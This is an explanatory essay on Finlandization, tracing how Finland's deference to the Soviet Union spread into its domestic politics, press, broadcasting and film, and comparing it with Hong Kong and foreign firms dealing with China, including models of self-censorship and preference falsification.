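# How accommodating a dominant power distorts domestic politics and speech

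## What does it mean for a country or firm to accommodate a dominant power?

Accommodating a dominant power means adjusting one's conduct to its wishes in order to avoid harm or keep a benefit. Small states do this with large neighbors, and so do newspapers, publishers, universities and companies that need something from a government they cannot influence. The standard example is Finland in the Cold War. It kept its independence, elections and market economy next to the Soviet Union, but for several decades its politicians and editors took care not to offend Moscow. More recent cases include Hong Kong since 2020 and the foreign firms, newspapers and scholars that want access to China. The stronger party could in principle also be a dominant AI actor, meaning a state, company or AI system whose lead in AI is so large that others depend on it or cannot resist it.

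A government can defer to a powerful neighbour in foreign policy alone. It can stay out of hostile alliances, keep quiet about the neighbour's wars, and put off a trade agreement if the neighbour objects. Finnish governments did all of this, staying officially silent when Soviet troops invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, as the historians Holmila and Ahonen recount in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, an essay on what Finland's experience might mean for Ukraine. Such deference may be distasteful, but it leaves citizens free to say what they think of the neighbour and vote for whom they like. Accommodation extends into domestic politics when the neighbour's wishes begin to determine which parties may govern, what publishers print and what children learn at school.

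Juho Kusti Paasikivi, the conservative who led Finland as prime minister and then president from 1944 to 1956, tried to keep accommodation out of domestic politics. He thought Finland had to recognise Soviet security interests, but only in its foreign relations. He accepted that many Finns disagreed with him, and asked them to understand the reasoning and refrain from undue hostility. His successor Urho Kekkonen, president from 1956 into the early 1980s, wanted them to agree. By the 1970s the boundary between foreign and domestic accommodation had mostly gone, and the diplomat Max Jakobson compared looking for it to drawing a line on water. The distinction still matters because admirers and critics of the Finnish model are often talking about different things. When the former US national security advisers Zbigniew Brzezinski and Henry Kissinger recommended something like it for Ukraine in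 2014, they had foreign policy in mind. Holmila and Ahonen largely grant that Finland's foreign policy brought stability, but call the domestic practices a disaster.

### Censorship and self-censorship

Censorship is suppression by order. An official forbids a text, or a law forbids a kind of text, and the state punishes people who publish it anyway. Self-censorship is withholding or softening true or sincerely held statements for fear of consequences, without a specific order to do so. Postwar Finland had some of both. The 1947 peace treaty outlawed anti-Soviet propaganda, and an April 1948 change to the criminal code exposed journalists to two years in prison for slandering a foreign state, if the president chose to press charges (David Arter, *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation?*, 2022). Neither provision named specific articles that editors had to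 drop, so an editor who dropped one was guessing at what the law might punish.

Some cases are hard to classify as either censorship or self-censorship. A workable test is whether anyone instructed the editor about the particular text, but it doesn't settle cases where the editor received only a hint. When Finland signed its treaty with Moscow in 1948, Time magazine reported that Finnish editors and politicians took an "official cue" to sweeten the news to dampen anti-Russian feeling, with President Paasikivi himself setting the tone on state radio. Motives for self-censorship also differ. The media historian Esko Salminen distinguishes passive self-censorship, done out of real worry for the country's safety, from active self-censorship, done for political advantage.

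A red line is the limit beyond which speech or conduct brings punishment. Stronger powers often leave it unclear, so cautious people stop well short of wherever it might be. Anticipatory compliance means doing what one guesses a stronger power wants before it asks. It is broader than self-censorship because it includes actions, such as leaving a party out of a coalition or rewriting a textbook, as well as silence. Preference falsification means publicly stating a view one does not privately hold because of social or political pressure. An editor who leaves the Soviet labour camps out of the paper is censoring himself; if he prints that the camps do not exist, knowing that they do, he is falsifying. In practice the two overlap. Ben Zyskowicz, a conservative member of the Finnish parliament since 1979, remembered that "it was necessary to deny the truth". Arter cites the remark as an example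 of passive self-censorship, though denial goes further than keeping quiet.

A broker is a domestic politician, owner or official whose influence at home depends on the outside power's trust. Kekkonen is the usual example. Brokers matter because they have their own reasons to keep people worried about displeasing the outside power.

### Where the word "Finlandization" came from

Finlandization occurs when a small state stays independent but defers to a powerful neighbour, and that deference spreads into its domestic politics and speech. The word refers to Finland but came from abroad. In 1953 the Austrian foreign minister, Karl Gruber, warned his government against following the Finnish example. The wartime Allies still occupied Austria, and its politicians were arguing over what neutrality between the blocs would involve. According to the historian Walter Laqueur's *A Postscript on Finlandization*,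 Gruber described the phenomenon without naming it.

Most accounts trace the word "Finlandization" to Richard Löwenthal, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, but they disagree about the date. Sariola, in *Finland and Finlandization*, gives 1961, after the Berlin crisis. Fred Singleton (1981), in *The Myth of 'Finlandisation'*, cites Löwenthal's December 1962 article in the magazine Encounter. Löwenthal himself said in 1974 that he had probably first used the word around 1966, when the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, proposed at a meeting in Bucharest that all military blocs dissolve. A printed article is better evidence than a memory, so the word probably dates from 1962 at the latest.

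The West Germans who used the term "Finlandization" were worried mainly about their own country. *Finlandization*, a 2022 lecture by Juhana Aunesluoma to former parliamentarians in Helsinki, traces *Finnlandisierung* to West German journalists and academics of the 1960s, who were discussing what might happen if American forces left and Soviet influence over the Federal Republic grew. Willy Brandt, the Social Democrat who became chancellor in 1969, set out to normalise relations with the Soviet Union and the other socialist countries, a policy known as Ostpolitik. His conservative opponents said it would lead to Finlandization. The Bavarian leader Franz Josef Strauss cited Finland as a warning in 1972, and the newspapers Die Welt and Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung campaigned along the same lines. Holmila and Ahonen conclude that the word is better evidence of these West Germans' anxieties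 than of Soviet or Finnish policy.

In November 1968 the Finnish Centre Party's journal Suomenmaa complained that slights against Finnish foreign policy came more from West Germany than from anywhere else. A few years later, according to an embassy telegram to the State Department, a Finnish diplomat told the American embassy that Finns were used to hearing the uncomplimentary term "Finlandization" from politicians like Strauss, but were troubled that a prominent American diplomat was using it. By 1979 the word had entered British domestic politics, and Peregrine Worsthorne, deputy editor of the Sunday Telegraph, was predicting Finlandization under a Labour government led by Tony Benn.

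"Finlandization" never had one meaning because so many people used the term. Singleton quotes a 1978 pamphlet by V. I. Punasalo (probably a pseudonym) that defined a Finlandized country as one with limited authority over its foreign policy and almost complete authority at home. The same pamphlet also blamed Finlandization for subservience in politics, the economy, theatre and literature, which is hard to reconcile with that definition. The Norwegian writer Nils Ørvik went further and suggested that President Kekkonen was knowingly allowing the slow Sovietisation of Finland. Kekkonen accepted the label in 1977, saying that if Finlandization meant political compromise with the Soviet Union, then Finland's whole postwar foreign policy was Finlandized, and the Finns were satisfied with the results. This defended Finland's foreign policy but did not address the charge about domestic life.

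Arter thinks Finlandization is distinctively Finnish and objects to prescribing a "Finnish model" to countries with other histories. That is a good objection to the advice Ukraine received in 2014. It is a weaker objection to using the word to describe something that can go wrong elsewhere, provided one checks each time whether its elements are present. The debate continues in The Globalist's *Finlandization* (2026), which treats the word as a former insult and recommends the present Finnish mindset to other Europeans, especially Germans.

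### Two Finnish words

Finnish has two nouns for Finlandization, where English and German have one. Both derive from Suomi, the Finnish name for Finland, and they differ roughly as "making" differs from "becoming". *Suomettaminen* is a large state's deliberate strategy to influence a small neighbour's politics, restrict its room for manoeuvre and undermine its sovereignty. In *suomettuminen*, the small state's leaders try to foresee what would provoke the large state and avoid it, hoping to preserve their independence. Arter takes these definitions from the historian Suvi Kansikas and calls the small state's behaviour preventative diplomacy.

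Pressure from the dominant power and self-restraint by the smaller state can occur together, as they did in Finland. In the autumn of 1958 Soviet disapproval helped to bring down a coalition government in Helsinki, and between 1954 and 1978 the Soviet side regularly proposed joint military exercises. Such pressure, *suomettaminen*, leaves evidence such as notes, demands and ambassadors' visits. When a Finnish party leader passed over a minister because Moscow might dislike him, there may have been no demand for a historian to find. Self-restraint is therefore harder to document, and it is easy to miss it or to assume a Soviet instruction that nobody gave. Historians still dispute how much of Finland's accommodation came from each.

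Finnish has a further derivative, *jälkisuomettuminen*, or post-Finlandization, for diplomatic habits that outlived the Soviet Union.

### Finland after 1944 and the FCMA Treaty

Finland fought the Soviet Union in the Winter War of 1939–40 and again from 1941 to 1944, the second time alongside Germany. It lost both wars, but the Red Army never occupied it. Under the armistice of September 1944 and the peace treaty of 1947, Finland gave up the Arctic province of Petsamo and leased the Soviet Union a naval base for fifty years. An Allied Control Commission under the Soviet politician Andrei Zhdanov supervised Finland's compliance until September 1947. According to the US Library of Congress's *Country Studies* volume on Finland, the country also took in more than 400,000 refugees from the lost territories, paid reparations in ships, machinery and timber products that consumed more than 2 per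 cent of national product a year until 1952, and tried and imprisoned its wartime president, Risto Ryti, and six other politicians. Moscow also kept Finland out of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe.

In February 1948, the month communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, Stalin wrote to Finland to propose a security treaty. At the time, Finnish communists ran the interior ministry, which controlled the state security police. Paasikivi summoned troops to Helsinki as a precaution against a coup and sent negotiators to Moscow. The Soviets first offered a text modelled on their treaty with Hungary, which would have created a military alliance, but dropped that idea when the Finns refused. According to *Dismantling the Soviet Security System* (Kansikas, 2017), a leak from the Finnish side helped by showing how far Finland could go. The two governments signed the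 Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance, or FCMA Treaty, on 6 April 1948.

Under Article 1 of the 1948 Finnish-Soviet treaty, Finland agreed to fight if Germany or any state allied with Germany attacked Finland, or attacked the Soviet Union through Finland. It would do so, if necessary, with Soviet help or jointly with Soviet forces. Finland had no duty to defend the Soviet Union anywhere else. Germany had no army in 1948, but once West Germany joined NATO in 1955, the phrase about its allies covered most of the West. Article 2 committed the two governments to confer if a threat of such an attack was established. In Article 6, each promised to respect the other's sovereignty and stay out of its internal affairs. The preamble acknowledged Finland's wish to remain outside the conflicts of the great powers, and Finnish governments based their claim to neutrality on that clause.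 Soviet leaders did not endorse the claim without reservation until Mikhail Gorbachev visited Helsinki in October 1989.

Article 2 had the widest effect. Consultations took place only if both sides agreed that they were necessary. But Soviet doctrine assumed that military help would arrive on Finnish soil, and Finns generally saw the entry of the Red Army as a possible first step to annexation. Finnish leaders therefore tried to avoid consultations by giving Moscow no reason to say that a threat existed. Many matters besides troop movements could then seem relevant. Soviet leaders came to argue that Finland should consult them before approaching Western organisations of many kinds. When Kekkonen visited Moscow in August 1972 to discuss a free trade agreement with the European Community, Leonid Brezhnev invoked the treaty in asking for a delay. Finland waited until the following year to sign.

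Article 6 should have prevented this kind of interference. Arter judges that Soviet pressure, which at times amounted to a veto over Finnish governments, broke it, most plainly in 1958. Keijo Korhonen (1973), in *Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance*, recalls Paasikivi's observation that treaties between states have no local court to rule on them and no policeman to enforce the ruling. Korhonen, then a senior official in the Finnish foreign ministry, was defending the treaty, which he compared to a re-insurance policy. He stressed that, unlike the Soviet treaties with Poland or Hungary, it imposed no general duty of military aid and no obligation to defend socialism. He is persuasive on the text. But he also declared that outsiders' doubts about Finnish independence had proved groundless, in the same year that parliament prolonged Kekkonen's presidency by four years without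 an election. Arter presents that extension as Moscow's condition for accepting the trade agreement.

Finland and the Soviet Union renewed the treaty three times, and it outlasted the Soviet Union by a few weeks. Negotiators had a replacement ready in December 1991, but the Soviet Union dissolved before it could be signed, so Finland signed a new treaty with Russia in January 1992.

### How the cases differ in law

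Finland was a sovereign state throughout, with its own army, courts and parliament, and it could refuse Moscow, as it did over the joint exercises. Hong Kong is a region of China. Its autonomy since the handover from Britain in 1997 rests on a Chinese statute, the Basic Law, which the national legislature's standing committee can interpret. On 30 June 2020 Beijing bypassed Hong Kong's legislature and imposed the National Security Law, against secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. A Hong Kong editor who drops a story may therefore be obeying, or trying to obey, the law of the place where he lives. Only what he does beyond the law's demands counts as anticipatory compliance, and with offences this broad it is hard to tell where the demands stop. Foreign firms owe China no allegiance. They want market access, which is permission, formal or informal, to sell, publish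 or operate in a country. If China demands too much they can leave, losing their sales and whatever they have invested. Finland could not leave, as Stalin told a Finnish delegation in October 1939, weeks before he invaded: "We can do nothing about our geography." Leaving is easier for a film studio, which forgoes ticket sales, than for a manufacturer with factories and staff in China that it cannot easily move.

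## How does a foreign power's displeasure turn into silence at home?

A government in Moscow or Beijing has no legal authority over an editor in Helsinki or New York. It can complain, hold up a trade agreement or refuse a visa, but somebody in the other country still has to decide what to leave out. Six mechanisms lead people to do that, and several can operate at once. Separating them matters because they lead to different predictions, especially about how quickly people would speak up if the pressure stopped.

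### Guessing at an unclear red line

Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature, gave the best-known account of this mechanism in *China: The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, a 2002 essay available at ChinaFile. He compared the Chinese censor to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier. It rarely moves, and the people underneath work out for themselves what might disturb it. Link contrasted this with the Soviet Union, where censors issued handbooks of forbidden phrases for Soviet writers. Editors in Helsinki had no such list.

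Link thinks the vagueness is deliberate. In 2001 China arrested two sociologists with American ties, Gao Zhan and Li Shaomin, and accused them of collecting "internal" documents, though many other scholars had collected such documents without trouble. If the police had explained what set these two apart, other researchers could have checked their own work against the explanation. Instead, a young professor cancelled a research trip even though she studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. She didn't think her topic was dangerous, but she had no idea what was, and she wondered about her friends and her itinerary. Link adds that a vague charge helps the police extract confessions and lets leaders arrest whomever they like under cover of law. Those uses require custody of the suspect, so the widespread fear matters most to a power trying to influence people abroad.

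People who have to guess what is allowed look at what happened to others. In *Amplifying Silence*, Stern and Hassid (2012) note that administrative punishment, prison and violence affect far fewer than 1 per cent of Chinese journalists and lawyers, and ask what keeps the rest in line. They point to "control parables", stories that colleagues tell about someone who went too far and why it ended badly. Ordinary journalists and lawyers create many of these stories, and ambiguous new regulations produce more of them. A parable can also encourage risk-taking by suggesting what is still possible. But one colleague's downfall probably makes a better story than a hundred articles that went unpunished, so the guesses are likely to err towards caution.

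A low rate of punishment is hard to interpret, because the authorities may be tolerant or may have frightened people so thoroughly that hardly anyone is left to punish. Governments also hide some of their repression. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that total repression in Russia stayed close to its maximum from 2020 to 2025, while the visible part rose.

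### An editor with 100 stories

A small example shows what an editor loses by having to guess which stories will be punished. Suppose he has 100 stories, whose value to the paper is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Ten of them, also spread evenly by value, would bring a penalty of 50. If he knows which ten, he drops them, because no story is worth 50, and prints the other 90.

Now suppose he knows only that one story in ten is forbidden. Every story seems to carry a 10 per cent risk and an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5. He drops the stories worth less than 5, about 50 of them, of which 45 are harmless. Five forbidden stories still appear, because they are worth more than 5 and he cannot tell them from the rest.

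The editor does much worse when the line is unclear. With a known line he prints stories worth about 450 and incurs no penalties, whereas with an unclear one he prints stories worth about 375 and incurs five penalties, leaving 125. The outside power also does worse if it only wanted to stop those ten stories. Vagueness suits a power that wants general caution. Link argues that clarity is better for curbing one specific kind of behaviour, while vagueness is better for intimidating a large group. A foreign government also has reason to be vague because a written list of forbidden stories would be evidence of interference.

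The result depends heavily on what the editor believes. A few variations on the same 100 stories show how much:

| What the editor believes | Stories dropped | Harmless stories dropped | Forbidden stories printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knows the ten forbidden stories | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Every story carries a 10% risk | about 50 | about 45 | about 5 |
| A rumour has raised the apparent risk to 20% | about 100 | about 90 | 0 |
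| The forbidden ten are among 20 suspicious stories | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The last row is probably closest to the position of an experienced journalist inside China. *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018), a survey experiment with Chinese media professionals, found that challenges to the Party's rule made censorship more intense, while complaints about government performance did so only when the political challenge was also strong. Website editors get direct instructions. *Censoring the News Before It Happens* (Link, 2013) describes hundreds of daily messages from government offices, including one that allowed stories about a deputy mayor's embezzlement if comments were disabled. Guesswork should be worst among people who receive no such instructions, including most people abroad.

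The example leaves out much else. An editor who could lose the whole newspaper cannot average his losses over 100 stories, so he will drop more than 50. A story's value to the paper also differs from its value to readers, who lose the 45 harmless stories without knowing it. The forbidden stories may well be the better ones, and if they were the ten most valuable, the guessing editor would print them all.

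The editor can also only print a story or drop it, whereas real editors soften stories. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models people who can tone down what they say and an authority that reacts to them. Each person wants to express dissent at some level δ between 0 and 1, and chooses an actual level a, no higher than δ. The authority notices with probability ν + (1 − ν)a, where ν is its surveillance, so stronger dissent is easier to spot. It punishes any dissent it notices above its tolerance, τ. The person's payoff is β(1 − δ + a) minus any punishment, where β is their boldness. If punishment is a fixed amount ψ, only people with β above ψ/(1 − τ) ever defy the authority, and those who do are the ones who want to express the most dissent. Everyone else who wants to go above τ expresses exactly τ. If punishment grows with the offence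 and surveillance is imperfect, moderates can instead say what they think, while people with strong views tone them down.

The study also simulated an authority that adjusted its tolerance, severity or surveillance in small steps and kept the changes that left it better off. In one run with 100,000 people, it began with low tolerance but little ability to enforce it. Punishing most of the population would have been too great a burden, so it relaxed until it allowed all dissent. Then it tightened gradually. People dissented a little less each time, and severe punishment became practical once most had complied. When people were bold enough on average and wanted to express a moderate amount of dissent, the authority almost never managed to suppress it. This supports the historian Timothy Snyder's advice, quoted in the study: "Do not obey in advance." But the evidence comes from a simulation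 that fixes each person's boldness from the start and assumes that surveillance is no burden to the authority.

If people censor themselves by guessing what is forbidden, they should avoid harmless subjects too, and return to them once the rules become clear. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), a study of Twitter after the National Security Law, offers some evidence of such overcaution. It found that politically sensitive posts were disproportionately likely to disappear from accounts in Taipei as well as in Hong Kong. But *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) complicates the idea that people censor themselves because they don't know what is forbidden. Karpa reminded some of 5,025 survey respondents in Kazakhstan that the government could monitor them, and they answered sensitive questions about 3 percentage points less often. The drop was 6.1 points among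 people who followed foreign media, who were likely to know which subjects were dangerous, and 0.9 points among those who did not.

Unclear limits also invite people to test them. The New Republic's *Lessons from China's Delicate Dance of Censorship and Expression* describes Chinese internet users who gain a limited freedom by probing for the limits. Heavy-handed censorship can backfire too. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), a review of research on autocracies, discusses the Streisand effect, in which suppressing something draws attention to it, and a "gateway effect", in which people who learn to get around one block then reach other forbidden material.

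### Punishing a group for one member's speech

A foreign power has little surveillance of its own inside another country's newsrooms and universities, but it can get colleagues to watch each other by punishing them for each other's speech. Suppose a reporter values publishing a story at 8 and expects to lose 5 for it. If only she would be punished, she publishes. If each of ten colleagues would also lose 1, the total loss is 15, more than the story is worth to her, and the ten have a reason to stop her, or at least to ask whether this is the right moment. They see her drafts and know her plans, and they may pressure her even if they dislike the foreign power as much as she does.

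Relatives serve the same purpose. Link reports that Chinese police invite returning emigrants for "chats" and ask whether they wish the best for their friends and relatives. He had heard roughly a dozen such accounts in his circle. His conduct is also good evidence for the mechanism. The Wire China's *Perry Link on Living with the Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2025) dates his ban from mainland China to 1996, so he had already lost his own access by 2002. Yet he left his friends' names out of the essay to spare them trouble, and admitted that the pressure was reaching him through them.

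Punishing a whole group for what one member says can lead the others to silence that member, but it can also unite them. After Zoom closed online meetings at Beijing's request, Human Rights Watch urged companies to refuse such demands together. If newsrooms and firms regularly defended the member who had provoked the punishment, pressure from colleagues would explain little of the silence. That explanation would also be doubtful if freelancers, whose articles endanger nobody else, were as cautious as staff reporters facing the same personal risk.

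### Brokers who make themselves indispensable

When a red line is unclear, people who can interpret it credibly gain influence. A politician whom the outside power trusts can tell his colleagues that a certain minister would be unwelcome, and few of them can check. In the example of the 100 stories, a broker who convinces the editor that the risk is 20 per cent rather than 10 can get all of them dropped, whatever the outside power wanted.

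The broker also argues that the alternative would be worse, and sometimes he is right. In *The prospects of small states in the Age of Trump*, published by the Danish Institute for International Studies, the political scientist Hans Mouritzen expects small states in a consolidated Russian sphere of influence to end up with Finlandization at best and a puppet regime at worst. If voters believe that, they may reasonably want a leader who can secure the better outcome, and he can provide a real service even if he exaggerates the need for it.

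Mouritzen had earlier tried to build a general theory of such deference in a 1988 book on Finlandization, which is mostly about Denmark and Sweden around the Second World War. The theory grew out of work that treats foreign policy as adaptation to outside pressure. *Adaptation as a Framework for the Analysis of Foreign Policy Behavior*, a 1977 article by Nikolaj Petersen, had distinguished dominance, balance, acquiescence and quiescence by how much influence a state has and how sensitive it is to outside stress. Mouritzen concentrated on acquiescence, in which a government accepts a net loss in its dealings with a stronger power to preserve something it values more. He predicted that concessions would change with international tension and with the balance between the power receiving them and its main rival.

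According to *Hans Mouritzen*, Underdal's (1991) review of the book, the evidence substantially supported several of these predictions but contradicted others. Mouritzen explained the failures partly through inertia, which he divided into eighteen categories of cause. Some stabilise any policy, while others preserve deference in particular. Brokers belong to the second group because their careers would suffer if deference ended. With eighteen categories to choose from, however, it is easy to explain a failed prediction after the fact. Underdal also doubted that governments choose a whole pattern of deference, which might instead build up from many small decisions. Brokers make many of those decisions, with their own positions in mind.

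Archives offer the best test of a broker's claims. If the outside power's own records match what he told people at home, he was little more than a messenger. If his rivals took office and got the same treatment, his special relationship mattered less than he claimed.

### Promotion of the cautious

Silence can spread through an organisation without anyone in it becoming more timid. Suppose half of a newspaper's new reporters are bold and half cautious, and that bold reporters are half as likely to be promoted at each stage. A third of those promoted once are bold, a fifth of those promoted twice, and a ninth of those promoted three times. The people at the top may sincerely feel free to print what they like, because they have never wanted to print anything dangerous. The owner may not intend this result, but may just prefer editors with good judgement and good contacts and find that the bold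 ones lack both.

Hiring can filter people in the same way. Gordon Chang, an American lawyer who had spent years introducing companies to China, left his practice in 1999 to write a book predicting the country's collapse. He told Link that major law firms would now find him too controversial to employ. This was his own estimate, and nobody had turned him down.

Direct evidence for this mechanism is thin, because it requires personnel records as well as published articles. A researcher could compare what people wrote before promotion with what their passed-over colleagues wrote in the same years. If the two groups were equally bold and the promoted ones became careful only afterwards, the responsibilities of the job would explain their caution better than selection would.

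### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran explains how a position can appear to have overwhelming support when many of its supporters privately reject it. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines a private preference as what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference as what he conveys to others.

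*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) places political positions on a line from 0, the government's position, to 1, the opposition's. A person whose private position is x gets reputation from his public position, which grows with the number of others who publicly agree, and integrity, which shrinks as his public position moves away from x. He ignores his own effect on the political outcome because it is tiny. If he expects a share S of the public to back the opposition, he joins it when F(S) + N(x) is greater than f(1 − S) + N(1 − x), where F and f are the reputational rewards for backing the opposition and the government, and N is the value of integrity. As S rises, people with milder private objections to the government also switch to the opposition.

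Small differences between people can have large effects on how many speak out. Imagine ten editors, each willing to criticise a powerful neighbour once enough other papers have done so. The numbers they require are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first editor publishes alone, and the others, who need at least two, stay silent. If the second editor needed only one, she would join, which would satisfy the third, and so on until all ten had published. An observer counting critical articles would see one in the first case and ten in the second, though the editors' opinions were almost the same.

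Kuran's evidence is that revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure, sixteen months before he fled, and as late as the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the monarchy would fall. Surprise alone does not prove that people had been hiding their views, since they might have changed their minds quickly. The model also needs adjusting for a foreign power. In Kuran's model, a government loses power when enough of the public deserts it, but Soviet power did not depend on Finnish opinion, and the Red Army would still have been across the border if every Finn had spoken frankly. Even so, when people hide their views, their compatriots can misjudge how many others agree with them, and so how alone they would be if they spoke.

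A gap between private and public opinion does not by itself show foreign pressure. Social media users surveyed in *Silence and Noise* (2026) reported such a gap. On average, they said they felt inclined to conform, although about 29 per cent said they amplified their true opinions. Finding no gap, for instance between people's answers in a secret ballot and in public, would be strong evidence against this mechanism. Karpa found that assuring respondents of privacy made no detectable difference to their answers, but his experiment does not distinguish between two explanations: they were hiding less than the theory suggests, or they didn't believe the assurance.

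### Habit across generations

People who avoid a subject for long enough may stop noticing that they avoid it. Link saw this in himself, writing that among China specialists the phrase "Taiwan independence" had acquired negative connotations, and that breaking Beijing's taboos felt culturally insensitive even though the taboos were political in origin. Younger people may never learn what their elders left out. *Private Truths and Public Lies*, Living Economics' teaching summary of Kuran's ideas, describes this as the long-run effect of preference falsification, giving the example that someone who has never heard that caste violates equality may never think of it.

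Once self-censorship is a strong enough habit, enforcement can lapse. In Media Helping Media's *Self censorship in journalism*, a journalism trainer recalls a newspaper that no longer had an editor to check stories for political flaws. The reporters censored themselves so well that the editor had moved to another organisation.

Habit and preference falsification predict opposite things when the pressure ends. People who were only pretending should speak up quickly and at about the same time, while people who have absorbed the taboo should keep observing it, with the longest-serving changing last, as the Finnish word for post-Finlandization implies. A quick change is therefore evidence against habit. Chen and Han (2025) found a quick change at British and American news sites that China blocked in 2019. Their coverage of China became more negative, although lost resources and a changed readership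 might explain part of that.

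## What did Finnish newspapers, broadcasters and publishers leave unsaid about the Soviet Union?

Finnish editors and publishers had to obey a few laws, but they also had to guess at a much larger number of wishes. The laws date from just after the war. On 16 October 1944, less than a month after the armistice, the foreign minister called for all printed matter aimed against Soviet interests to be removed immediately from shops and libraries. The justice minister, Ernst von Born, sent the state library office a similar instruction. Raikas (2018), in *Kääntämistä punakynällä*, a Helsinki thesis on the censorship of translated books, puts the number of titles at about 300. Nordenstreng, in *Freedom of Speech in Finland 1766-2016*, writes of thousands of books, perhaps because he is counting copies. Most of the books were originally written in Finnish or Swedish, and they included memoirs by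 Finns who had been in Soviet labour camps.

Librarians, who worked for the municipalities, complied reluctantly with the order and tried to decide for themselves which books it covered. They kept the removed books in separate cupboards, which some called "poison cupboards", and gradually let researchers use them. The general public got access in 1958.

The 1947 peace treaty's ban on anti-Soviet propaganda applied only to organisations. It obliged Finland to keep fascist groups, and others that spread propaganda hostile to the Soviet Union, from operating. The 1948 change to the criminal code affected journalists more directly, because it covered print, pictures and any other means of expression, and carried a threat of prison. The president decided whether to prosecute, so editors had to guess the president's view as well as a court's. However, no Finnish authority after 1947 had the power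 to stop a book or an article before it appeared.

Finlandization seems to have reached its high point later than the 1948 amendment, where Raikas places it. After Stalin's death in 1953, Finnish newspapers criticised the Soviet Union openly and publishers began to reissue the camp memoirs, although the amendment was still in force. Something other than the law must explain why editors were more careful in 1975 than in 1955.

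### How complaints reached editors

The press department of the Soviet embassy in Helsinki read the columns and editorials of Finnish newspapers. When it found something it disliked, it was quick to complain to the Finnish foreign ministry, according to Kortti's *Cold War Finnish News Journalism* (2022). A Finnish official might then raise the matter with the editor as a question of Finland's interests. An appeal from a Finnish official is harder to dismiss than a foreign diplomat's complaint, and it leaves less trace of foreign pressure.

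In 1958 Kari Suomalainen, the cartoonist of Helsingin Sanomat, Finland's largest newspaper, entered a competition in London with a parody of Ilya Repin's painting of barge haulers on the Volga. The haulers were the countries of Eastern Europe, and Nikita Khrushchev was shouting "Shame on you Imperialists" at Western leaders. An enlargement was to hang opposite the United Nations headquarters in New York. The foreign minister, Johannes Virolainen, who was in New York, wrote to the prime minister, Karl-August Fagerholm, wanting him to ask the paper's editor-in-chief, Eljas Erkko, not to bring the cartoon there. Press freedom was precious, Virolainen wrote, but "the freedom of a country is even more important". Soviet disapproval helped bring down Fagerholm's coalition that same year, so Virolainen had reason to be nervous.

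Erkko himself was no friend of Moscow. He also published the Finnish edition of Reader's Digest, and American officials were amazed at how much anti-communist material he got into it. He told them he liked to touch the danger line without crossing it, relying more on instinct than brains. This is the same guessing described in the previous section, but Erkko enjoyed it. Newspapers became more cautious after a 1961 Soviet note invoking the FCMA Treaty frightened the country, and Kortti dates real deference to the late 1960s.

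By the early 1970s, the pressure also came from business. Some large Finnish companies that sold to the Soviet Union, among them the hosiery maker Hyvon-Kudeneule, refused to advertise in Uusi Suomi, the newspaper of the conservative National Coalition Party, because they did not want to irritate their Soviet customers. The paper could lose advertising income this way without any action from Moscow.

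Individual journalists also came under pressure. *Mediacensuur in Finland tijdens de Koude Oorlog*, a Dutch thesis based on interviews with former correspondents and policymakers and on the foreign ministry's archives, found that the Finnish government and the embassy both told journalists when an article had displeased them. Some critical journalists lost their jobs. Migrant Tales' *Cold war journalism in Finland* gives the recollections of a journalist who began working for Finnish and foreign media in 1986. The foreign ministry warned him several times about his writing on Finnish foreign policy and Soviet human rights violations, and one official threatened him with a blacklist. This is one man's memory, and he is angry about what happened, but he started work a year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, when Soviet newspapers were about to become much freer.

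Helsingin Sanomat had no correspondent in Moscow until 1975, because of Erkko's hostility to the Soviet government. It took most of its Soviet and East European news from Western publications such as Life and The Times. It also bought articles from the Information Research Department, a propaganda unit of the British Foreign Office, and from Forum World Features, a London news agency founded by the CIA. Finnish readers in the 1950s and 1960s therefore got a good deal of covert Western propaganda along with the silence about Moscow. Erkko's son and successor, Aatos, kept the paper's Western outlook but wanted good relations with President Kekkonen and the Soviet Union. The Moscow office was part of that effort. It presumably improved the paper's reporting, but it also gave the Soviet authorities something they could take away. Uusi Suomi, however, had kept a correspondent in Moscow since 1957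 and still offended people there.

### Broadcasting and film

The Soviet embassy found state radio and television much easier to influence than the newspapers. Finland had dozens of papers, with different owners and party loyalties, but one broadcasting company, Yle, which operated under a government charter. Yle's first post-war director general was a left-wing socialist just out of prison, and its Moscow correspondents were usually communists. Yle was the only broadcaster to belong to both the West European and the East European broadcasting unions. Saarenmaa and Cronqvist searched its programme database for 1970 to 1989 and found a lasting interest in East Germany and long-term cooperation with East German television. Such contacts do not prove that the programmes were flattering. But the British government did not trust Yle to give Finns reliable news, and it kept the BBC's Finnish service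 going until 1997, forty years after the BBC had stopped broadcasting to the rest of Scandinavia.

As late as 1985, Finnish viewers did not get to see a British documentary whose Finnish title means "As the Bear's Neighbour", because it showed Finnish-Soviet relations in a bad light.

The state censored films throughout the period. The 1919 Freedom of the Press Act protected print from prior control but left films to separate rules. Anyone could make a film, but a state board had to approve it before cinemas could show it. After the war the board followed the same policy that had removed books from libraries. Its best-known decision was to ban *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, a 1970 film by the Finnish director Caspar Wrede about a prisoner in a Soviet labour camp. The board judged that the film might harm relations with the Soviet Union, and the Supreme Administrative Court upheld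 the ban. When Swedish television broadcast the film, Finland shut down the transmitter in the Åland islands that would have let Finns there watch it.

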